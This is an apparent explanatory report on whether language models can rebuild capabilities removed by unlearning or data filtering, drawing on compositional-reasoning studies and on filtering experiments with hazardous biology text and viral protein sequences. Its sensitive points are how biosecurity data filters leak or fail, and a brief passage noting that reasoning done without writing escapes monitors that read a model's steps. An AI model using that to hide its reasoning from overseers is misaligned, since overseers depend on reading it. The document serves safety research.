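Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models have limited inventive ability. In the earlier version, they explain that models can find algorithms reachable by gradual search but struggle with those that require a counterintuitive leap. This fairly describes their results, but the models were small, and in October 2026 a far more capable model found an algorithm that many experts had thought impossible.

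The algorithm solves 3-SAT, a problem about logical conditions. There are n variables, each of which is either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether any choice of values satisfies all the conditions at once. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post on the discovery, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis in 1999. It states that there is a number c > 0 such that

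every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps

Better algorithms could make c smaller, but under the hypothesis it cannot go below some limit. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an algorithm that goes below every such limit. Here o(n) is a quantity whose ratio to n approaches zero as n grows. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An internal OpenAI model independently proved a similar result.

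Nobody had removed anything from the Claude model, so this was not recomposition after unlearning. But it avoids the main weakness of the unlearning experiments, because the model could not have remembered an algorithm that nobody had published. It had to build the algorithm from existing mathematics, as a model with a perfectly removed capability would have to.

The discovery also shows how badly people can misjudge how close they are to an answer. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for 27 years, yet two of them posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement, as Computational Complexity reports. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simplification. An answer can be fairly short and still escape experts for decades, so the failure of experts or small models to find something is weak evidence that a stronger model would fail too.

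A limit found by testing small models applies only to those models and the effort they were allowed. In the earlier version of Zhao and colleagues' study, a model could work with at most 60,000 tokens at a time, while Claude wrote more than 200 times as many. Even years later, someone could extract the harmless knowledge left in an old open model and give it to a newer model that reasons better. A removal that held when the developer tested it may therefore stop working without any change to the model itself.

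However, the 3-SAT result does not give a success rate. Zhao and colleagues published their failures along with their successes, whereas AI companies mostly announce successes. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, made this point about an earlier set of discoveries. An internal OpenAI model had solved ten mathematical problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. One success is enough to refute a claim that models can't invent difficult algorithms, but a developer can't use it to estimate the chance of rebuilding a particular one.

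### Cheap checking

Algorithms are a favourable case for recomposition because a computer can check them almost at once. Suppose a model makes 500 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 percent, and if each check takes two seconds, checking them all takes about 17 minutes. A model that failed to recover an algorithm in 128 attempts might therefore still recover it in a longer search.

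If each check were an experiment that took a week, running 500 one after another would take nearly ten years, and the chance of a success in the first year would be only about 41 percent. Experiments also use up materials and can give a wrong result, for instance when a contaminated sample makes a good method fail. A program that fails a test can be run again under exactly the same conditions, which makes the fault much easier to find.

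Even in programming, much of the models' success comes from quick, reliable feedback. In the earlier version of the study, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded less than half as often when it was told whether each program had passed but not why it had failed. In a laboratory, a person may learn only that something did not work, and may lack the tacit skill to see why. A stronger model can reduce the number of experiments needed by suggesting better ones, but somebody still has to carry them out.

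## Facts and skills learned separately: when models combine them

To reinvent Dijkstra's algorithm after losing it, a model has to combine ideas it still has. This is an example of compositional generalization, which means succeeding on new combinations of facts or skills learned separately. All recomposition depends on this ability, but researchers can study it without removing anything. They teach a model the parts, keep the combination out of its training, and then test the model on the combination, so a correct answer can't come from leftover memory.

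Models from 2023 and 2024 often failed tests that required combining separately learned facts and skills, even when they knew each one. Models do much better when they write out intermediate steps or have practiced combining other facts and skills.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A developer who filters training data can remove every document that states a fact, but other documents may still hint at it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could infer a fact from such hints alone. They gave Paris the label "City 50337" and trained models on its distance and direction from other cities. One training document put it 11,800 kilometres from Santiago, and another 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. No single document contains enough information to identify Paris, because each distance only places the unknown city on a circle around a known one.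 Two circles cross at no more than two points, and a third distance shows which point is right.

The researchers made the task harder by adding random errors of up to 200 kilometres and using only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 training examples per city. Then they asked the models which city each label stood for, without letting them reason in writing. Ten trained versions of GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred. Given five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, they assigned a 57 percent probability to the one people eat in the hidden city.

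GPT-3.5 failed when the researchers put as many as 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of training it on them. The trained models therefore probably worked out the cities during training, not when asked. This kind of inference leaves no written trace, so a developer could miss it.

However, the test favoured the models in several ways. They already knew where Paris is and what people eat there, and only had to connect a new label to it. A model whose developer has filtered out a whole subject may have nothing to connect the hints to. The hidden cities were also famous. When the right answer was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when given distances to nearby Turkish cities. Specialist knowledge poses a similar problem, since texts rarely mention it and there is often a better-known answer close to the right one. Real training data would also scatter the hints among vast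 amounts of irrelevant text.

Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences about anything dangerous, because that would require much more complex reasoning. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

### Two-step questions

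A model that has all the facts may still fail to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models pairs of invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts in a pair never appeared in the same training document. The researchers then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

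The training included 450 other pairs along with two-step questions and answers, to show the models how such questions work. The test used 243 pairs for which the models had seen only the separate facts. All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the separate facts perfectly. They did well on the two-step questions when they could first write the intermediate fact, such as that Russ is married to Hay, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

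Balesni and colleagues suggest an explanation. A language model produces each word in one pass through a fixed series of layers. It learns from the first fact to give "Hay" as an output, and from the second to take "Hay" as an input. To answer in one pass, it would have to look up the birthplace using its own internal version of "Hay" partway through the pass, and learning the facts separately doesn't prepare it for that. If it writes the name down, "Hay" becomes part of the text it reads on the next pass, and it can look up the birthplace as usual.

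The facts might also be stored in the wrong order. If the layers that hold Hay's birthplace come before those that hold Russ's marriage, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training earlier layers on the marriages and later layers on the birthplaces. The models still failed, so the order of storage can't be the only problem.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined the failure inside a small model they trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model could join two facts if the second had been the second step of some training question. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed close to chance even after much longer training. By the fifth of its eight layers, the model had usually identified the link between the two facts, which would be Hay in the example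 above. But the remaining layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output, and did not use the link to look up another fact.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the model's design so that information passed through the same layers twice, and the model could then join all the kinds of pairs they tested. The second pass does much the same job inside the model as writing the name down, because it returns the intermediate result to layers that can look things up.

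Even ordinary models sometimes join facts in one pass. In the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, models had some success when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also join an invented fact to one from their original training. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20 percent of such questions correctly. It knew only about 65 percent of the real-world facts involved, so the 20 percent somewhat understates its ability to join facts.

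More recent models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions about real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Without writing out its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 percent, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse. Models could have memorised some of the answers, though few texts are likely to connect Tesla's age at death with radon.

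These failures offer little protection after a removal, because models can usually reason in writing before they answer. A developer who tests an unlearned model only on immediate answers may conclude that it can't deduce a deleted family relationship, even though it could do so with one line of written reasoning. The failures also have a safety benefit, which partly motivated the research by Balesni and colleagues. If a model has to write down its steps to combine what it has learned, people or monitoring programs can read them.

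### Several skills in one text

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can combine skills by asking them for short texts that show several at once. It drew the skills at random from a list of 101, including metaphor and various kinds of logical argument, and the topic from a list of 100. A model has very likely seen each skill before, since each has a Wikipedia entry or listing, but there are too many possible combinations for it to have seen most of them.

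One task asked GPT-4 for three sentences about dueling that show a metaphor, everyday physics, a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is true of most members of a group) and self-serving bias. GPT-4 wrote as a duelist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and is as sure of winning as of objects falling to the ground. The duelist claims to be nimble because most renowned duelists, a group the duelist belongs to, are nimble, and says that only uneven ground could lead to a loss. GPT-4 used four sentences instead of three, but corrected the length when asked to recheck its answer. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to complete such a task themselves.

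GPT-4 earned full marks on 94 percent of tasks with two skills, 52 percent with four and 29 percent with six, counting the best of three attempts. Most of the other models scored 5 percent or less with just three skills.

Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of the combinations GPT-4 could have seen in training. The expected number of times that a particular combination of k skills appears with a particular topic is at most

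p_s^k × p_t × L

Here p_s is the average frequency of a skill, p_t that of a topic, and L the number of sentences in the training text. Their upper limits, estimated from a large public collection of text, are 1.44 percent, 0.22 percent and 50 billion. For five skills, the result is about 0.07, so at most about 7 percent of the combinations should have appeared in the training text. In the strictest version of the test, which left out common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 percent of tasks with five skills. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, more than a third of its successes must have been on new combinations.

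The estimate assumes that skills occur independently of one another, which the researchers checked only for pairs. GPT-4's training text is secret and may be larger than the public collection. The case is much stronger for six skills, where the limit is 0.1 percent and GPT-4 scored 8 percent. The training text would have to be dozens of times larger to explain that score.

These results are from 2023, when small models could hardly combine skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) showed that training on examples helps. They trained two small models on about 14,000 texts written by GPT-4. The texts that showed a single skill covered the whole list of skills, but those that combined two or three used only literary and rhetorical ones. The models then had to combine the remaining skills, such as logic and common sense.

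Before this training, LLaMA-2-13B could combine three of the remaining skills in 4 percent of tasks. Training on single-skill texts alone raised this to only 5 percent, while adding the texts with two and three skills raised it to 37 percent. Mistral-7B improved from 8 to 49 percent with the full training. Practice in combining some skills helped the models combine others, an ability the researchers call a "meta-skill". But even after the full training, LLaMA-2-13B succeeded in only 9 percent of tasks with four skills and 2 percent with five.

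Putting a metaphor and a syllogism in the same paragraph is also easier than carrying out a procedure, because neither depends on the other. Each step in a procedure uses the result of the one before, so one mistake can ruin everything after it.

### Learning to compose functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model can learn to apply one known operation to the result of another. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so that "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another removes vowels, which turns "tiheas" into "ths". Llama-3.1-8B first learned each function separately. Later prompts gave only the names, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about each function.

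The researchers then trained some copies of the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained another copy to imitate correct solutions that the model itself had written. They tested the copies on functions that the model had never practised combining.

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
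| Imitation of correct solutions with two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on problems that combine two functions also raised the model's score on problems that combine four, from 1 percent to about 15 percent. The model had therefore learned something about combining functions that applied beyond the problems it had practised.

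All these models could write out their reasoning, so that ability alone is not enough for combining functions. On problems with three functions, the models without successful training in composition applied one function and ignored the others more than half the time. One model correctly interleaved the letters of two strings but then failed to apply a second function. After reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, the model no longer ignored any, and most of its remaining mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly. The experiment itself may partly explain the weak starting point, because the model had just trained on some 116,000 solutions that each involved only one function and may have learned to stop after one.

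The ability to compose functions also carried over to a different task. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17 percent of problems with three numbers. It solved 35 percent after reinforcement learning on string problems, including problems with two functions, but no Countdown problems. A model that had the same string training but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

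Practising skills separately often does not teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on each skill, but in almost all cases they did not reliably solve problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

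Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can get a model to start combining skills or can only strengthen a habit it already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models trained on chains of three to five calculations improved only if they had earlier seen two-part examples, which the paper describes as in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. The results may be compatible, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that a model sometimes gives. Yuan and colleagues began with problems that combined two functions, and their model could already solve many of these with enough attempts. A model that starts with chains too long for it to ever solve receives no reward to learn from.

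An experiment in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also supports this explanation. Models given reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions, without first being trained on examples of composition, stayed below 3 percent accuracy. Training on such examples first brought other models to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50 percent. The models trained without the examples did not catch up even with twice as much training.

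Practice with short chains also helps on more realistic problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the other. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69 percent of three-part problems, compared with 40 percent after training on the original problems. A model with 30 billion parameters solved 78 percent after training on the pairs, compared with 58 percent after training on the originals.

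The Countdown result is most worrying for a developer who removes a capability but leaves its parts in place. Models now get much of their practice in multi-step reasoning from mathematics and programming, and they may apply it in subjects where they have never combined anything. The same experiment gives some reason for optimism about removing the parts themselves, because practice in combining skills did not help the model when it lacked the basics. But both tasks have exact rules and clear answers, and the experiment used only one fairly small model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of real-world skills are harder to separate.

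### The arithmetic of chained steps

Some of the strongest evidence against composition is that models fail more often as problems get longer. In research that Balesni and colleagues cite, Dziri and colleagues found that language models got much worse at tasks such as arithmetic with many digits as the problems became more complex. Simple probability predicts some of this. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

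pⁿ

At 90 percent reliability, ten steps succeed about 35 percent of the time.

Some of the results above are close to this pattern. A two-step question requires one connection between facts, and a three-step question requires two. If Gemini 3 Pro has a 60 percent chance of making each connection, it should answer 36 percent of three-step questions correctly, and it actually answered 34 percent. For Opus 4, the same calculation gives about 10 percent, and the actual score was 7 percent.

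The string problems got harder faster than this. Even at only 80 percent accuracy per function, the model of Yuan and colleagues should have solved about half the problems with three functions, but it solved 27 percent. One reason may be that many of the functions lengthen the string, for instance by doubling every letter, so the model has more letters to get wrong in later steps. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, models solved about 61 percent of chains of four when no function changed the length, instead of 50 percent.

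The arrangement of the steps matters too. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the solutions that models found in Countdown. The models learned balanced calculations such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), although both use three operations. The models continued to have trouble with calculations nested towards the right. In a − (b ÷ (c + d)), for example, the model has to write a and b before it reaches c + d, which it must calculate first.

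Checking and retrying can greatly improve a model's odds. If each attempt at a step has an independent 90 percent chance of success and the model notices every failure, one retry raises the reliability of each step to 99 percent.

| Steps | No retries | Up to one retry per step | Up to two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 95% |

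A model needs far fewer steps to complete a chain if each step is checked than if only the final result is. With unlimited retries, a 50-step chain takes about 56 steps on average, including retries, when every step is checked. If only the final result is checked, the model has to run the whole chain about 194 times on average, which is almost 10,000 steps.

An imperfect check can still make a chain of steps much more reliable. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes a chain of ten about 35 percent of the time. With unlimited retries and a check that catches 80 percent of mistakes and never rejects a correct step, each step ends up correct about 98 percent of the time, and the chain succeeds about 80 percent of the time.

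Retries help much less if the model makes the same mistake every time. A model that succeeds at 90 percent of steps might slip occasionally on any kind of step, or it might do nine kinds perfectly and always fail at the tenth. In the second case, retrying won't complete a chain that includes the tenth kind.

Yuan and colleagues found such a difference when they allowed many attempts at problems with five functions. With one attempt, the model that had practised composing was 4 percentage points ahead of the model that had only learned the functions. With about 1,000 attempts, it was about 25 points ahead. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026), a model that had learned only elementary steps rarely solved certain problems even with far more attempts, but could solve them after reinforcement learning.

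The strongest models can now complete long chains of steps. The Claude model that found the new 3-SAT algorithm wrote 14 million tokens, and it could not have got that far if every small mistake had ruined the result. When a model fails at a ten-step task, its developer therefore needs to know why. If the model can't do one of the steps, more attempts won't help, but if it only makes occasional mistakes, a better way of checking its work may be enough.

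## Language models trained without texts on hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues studied removal across a larger subject than family facts or textbook algorithms, which are small enough for researchers to list. They trained language models from scratch with and without texts on dual-use biology and compared what the models knew. The filtered models did much worse on specialised questions, and no better than chance in the strictest version of the test, even though they still knew plenty of ordinary science. General knowledge therefore did not make up for the missing texts. But the test asked for immediate answers, so it measured what the models could recall rather than what they could have worked out.

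### Choosing what to leave out

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with many more scientific papers.

O'Brien and colleagues built their filters from a collection of scientific papers that experts had already marked as close to hazardous knowledge. They used a language model to extract technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere from about 15,000 of these papers. After further checks, the list had 6,178 terms. The stronger filter removes every document that contains at least two of them, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the first phase of training and 9.4 percent in the second. The weaker filter works the same way in the first phase, but in the second a small classifier checks the flagged documents, and nearly half are kept.

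Both filters removed a lot of harmless text. On labelled test documents, the list of terms caught 98 percent of the target papers, but only about half of the documents it flagged were target papers. Even with the classifier, the filter removed a news report on oil prices and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the Covid-19 pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The filtered models therefore probably lost some ordinary biology as well as specialised biology, which would have made the missing knowledge harder to rebuild.

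### A test that models can partly guess

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions about specialist knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The test is therefore a proxy for the ability to help someone make a weapon, and a high score shows only that a model knows the surrounding literature.

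A model can also score well without knowledge of the subject. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right. Three other language models got between 50 and 55 percent right when given the four options without the question. Test writers often make the correct answer more detailed or more cautious than the others, and models use these differences to choose answers.

O'Brien and colleagues dealt with the problem in two ways. They removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also made a version that hides the options, so the model can't compare them and eliminate the odd ones. A program calculates the probability the model gives each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions, because some of the original questions make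 no sense without the options.

### Filtered and unfiltered models compared

| Test | Chance | Unfiltered | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 25% | 53% | 40% | 41% |
| WMDP-Bio, 405 guessable questions | 25% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| WMDP-Bio, the other 868 questions | 25% | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 25% | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| MMLU, a test of 57 subjects | 25% | 45% | 43% | 45% |
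| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | – | 56% | 56% | 58% |

With the options hidden, both filtered models scored at about chance, while the unfiltered model scored above it. This suggests that ordinary biology was not a good substitute for the missing texts on this version of the test. The filtered models' general scores hardly changed.

When the filtered models could see the answer options, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. On the 868 harder questions, they scored 9 or 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. One possible reason is that ordinary biology helps a model reject wrong answers. A student who has never studied a particular virus may still know enough about cells to rule out two of four options. This would be a weak form of recomposition. But these questions are also partly guessable. Three models that saw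 only the options got between 27 and 34 percent of them right, as calculated from the published figures. Some relevant documents may also have slipped through the filter, and the scores aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The filtered models' low scores don't seem to come from unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 100,000 questions from other subjects, and both gained only about 2 points. There is more reason to distrust multiple-choice tests after another experiment, in which the researchers added deliberately false biology documents to the training data. They hoped to lower the scores further, but the scores often rose. They suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

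The filtered models resisted retraining on the missing subject more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed, which suggests that filtering had left the knowledge out rather than hidden it. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, so more general knowledge did not bring the specialised knowledge back. They could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it.

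### Recall without reasoning

The models of O'Brien and colleagues were not trained as chatbots, and they answered each question in a single turn with no opportunity to reason in writing. A filtered model could therefore fail some WMDP-Bio questions even if it had everything it needed to work out the answers, like the models that could not answer two-step questions immediately.

Many WMDP-Bio questions ask what researchers observed in a particular experiment. General principles seldom determine such a result, so someone who hasn't read the paper would have to repeat the experiment. This makes the benchmark a favourable case for the view that dangerous knowledge can be separated from harmless knowledge, just as a family tree is a favourable case for the opposite view. A practical task may depend on only a few such results, and a person attempting it might find a substitute for a missing one,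 which a multiple-choice question does not allow.

The models were also weak for their time. The unfiltered one got 53 percent of all WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 72 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size trained on far more text. Even so, the contract for the computing time used to train the models came to $476,000, which helps explain why public experiments on filtering use small models. Researchers could test recomposition more directly by leaving a harmless speciality out of the training data of a model that reasons well, then giving the model plenty of time to derive the missing knowledge.

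### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering worked better on larger models, in tests on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If a model can rebuild a missing subject from neighbouring ones, filtering should work less well on larger models, because they should be better at rebuilding it. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep biology intact.

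One study compared a filter that removes whole documents about medicine with one that removes only the medical tokens. It measured the effect by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. The largest model trained with the token filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. For the document filter, the factor was about 30. Both factors were smaller for smaller models.

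These factors correspond to smaller differences in model size, because computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters in models trained as these were. A factor of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 20 million parameters. That is smaller than any model Rathi and Radford list, so the exact figure is uncertain. A factor of 30 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters.

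The largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Answering a health question in its own words, one model wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores in other subjects stayed about the same, except that the token filter slightly lowered biology scores. So the models kept most of their knowledge of biology, but it did not enable them to answer medical questions.

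Filtering had a larger effect in larger models, which is evidence against easy recomposition, but only over this range of sizes. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered models, so the gap widened. None of these models could reason well enough to derive much medicine from biology, so the trend would not reveal an ability to do so that emerges only in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

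The difference between the two filters shows how widely information about a subject can be scattered. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from English web pages that quoted French phrases. Similarly, medical remarks appear in articles about farming, sport or history that a document filter leaves in place. If a filtered model later seems to have inferred a missing fact, it may have learned it from one of these passages.

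### Separating fields inside a model

Removing one field from a model is easier if the model stores it apart from the others. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) by training six models of 254 million parameters each on the same English Wikipedia articles. Biology articles could change only a small reserved section of the network for a share of the training that ranged from none in the first model to all in the sixth. The longer this restriction lasted, the more the model's internal representations of biology differed from those of other subjects.

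The researchers then used three unlearning methods to remove biology from every model. With two of the methods, removing the same amount of biology did about a quarter as much damage to other subjects in the models with the most separate biology as in the model with the least. With the third, the damage was only about 1.3 times smaller, a difference within the margin of error. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, the fields closest to biology, were damaged more than distant ones. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed the models in other ways too, but the articles and the unlearning methods were the same for every model.

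How much a removal damages neighbouring knowledge therefore depends on how the developer trained the model as well as on the subject. Even if a model stores two fields separately, someone might still deduce facts in one from facts in the other. A cleaner removal may even make the lost capability easier to rebuild, because more of the neighbouring knowledge remains.

A developer can also suppress a subject during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of the removed documents, which made the model assign that text a lower probability. They trained models with up to about a billion parameters and compared this method with filtering alone and with filtering followed by unlearning.

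The table shows how much worse their largest models were than a model trained on everything at predicting the correct answers to medical and biological questions. The last column divides the decline in biology by the decline in medicine.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Biology ÷ medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.33 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.24 |
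| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

(The figures are increases in loss. The medical and biological questions come from different tests, so the ratios are useful mainly for comparing methods.)

Filtering documents harmed the model's ability in biology about a third as much as in medicine, even though filtering doesn't train a model to avoid any subject. Some of the removed documents must have taught biology as well, which supports the view that neighbouring fields are interconnected. Suppression during training did over three times as much damage to medicine as filtering alone, but only slightly more damage to biology.

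The suppressed model also needed about 20 times as much retraining as the filtered one before it could predict medical text as well as a model trained on everything. That was still only about 0.01 percent of its original training. Predicting medical text is probably easier than answering specialised questions, because a model can improve quickly by picking up the style and vocabulary of medical papers. Filtering followed by unlearning had harmed performance on medical text the most at first, but needed far less retraining to undo.

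Glarou and Jaggi did not test whether their models could recover medical knowledge by reasoning from what else they knew. Suppression might make this harder because it discourages all medical statements, including ones the model could have inferred. If so, the model might still contain the knowledge needed for the inference, and a person could use it.

### Filtering by AI companies

Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies use basic filtering of training data as part of their safety measures. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, which anyone can download and modify. Their own experiments use biological sequences rather than text.

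AI companies publish little about what they remove from their training data. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025 and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how much, or how it had tested the result.

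In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They trained medium-sized models with and without those documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which removed a third of the model's lead over the 25 percent expected by chance. Performance on general knowledge, programming, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly.

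Two thirds of the lead may have survived because the filter missed relevant documents, because the questions were partly guessable, or because harmless science supplies some of the answers. Chen and colleagues used ordinary WMDP questions and don't mention removing the guessable ones, so their result can't show which explanation is right. The unfiltered model's lead was also less than 9 points, which left little room for a filter to show an effect.

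Developers also can't be sure that a filter works until they have trained a model on the filtered data. In the researchers' comparison of filters, one classifier was the best at recognising harmful documents in a trial that used artificial documents written by a language model. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter.

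A stricter filter would remove more, but Chen and colleagues found that the main loss would be in ordinary chemistry and biology. This is a serious drawback for a company whose customers include scientists. The more a model can infer from general science, the wider the filter has to be, and the less useful the model becomes for research. Rathi and Radford suggest offering two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model search a restricted database when it is working for a trusted user. Both proposals depend on the company keeping control of its model.

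With an open-weight model, the developer gives up that control. According to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. Outsiders can test a released model, but without knowing what the developer removed, they can't tell whether a correct answer came from a document the filter missed or from the harmless science it left in.

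## Protein models trained without viral sequences

A developer can remove viral proteins from training data much more exactly than text on a given topic, because protein databases record the organism that each sequence comes from. A text filter has to judge what each document is about, and it misses some. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. Larger filtered models were still better than smaller ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but the improvement was only about a third as large as in the unfiltered models. The filtered models' improvement came from the proteins that the filter had left in.

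### Predicting hidden amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Each of the 20 standard amino acids has its own letter, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the announcement of one such model, describes how the developer hides part of each protein and trains the model to predict what is missing.

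To do this well, a model has to learn regularities in the sequences. *Evaluating the advancements in protein language models for encoding strategies*, a review, notes that amino acids that have stayed the same throughout evolution are often critical to a protein's function. Training on many species lets a model learn what their proteins have in common. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) studied ESM-2, the type of model that Maiwald and colleagues used. As the title indicates, it learns statistics about short patterns of amino acids that interact.

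A model trained in this way can also predict the effects of mutations without special training. Researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the new amino acid and the original. If the new one is much less probable, the mutation is likely to harm the protein. They test these predictions against laboratory measurements of many mutations in the same protein. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of the mutations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

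Some developers leave viral sequences out of the training data for open models because they worry that someone could use the models to help design a dangerous virus. EvolutionaryScale removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of ESM3-open, the downloadable version of its model. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (such as animals, plants and fungi) so that their open DNA model would not spread the ability to design harmful human viruses.

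### Four nested filters

Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 49.5 million protein sequences. They also made four filtered versions of this collection. Each broader filter also removes everything the narrower ones remove.

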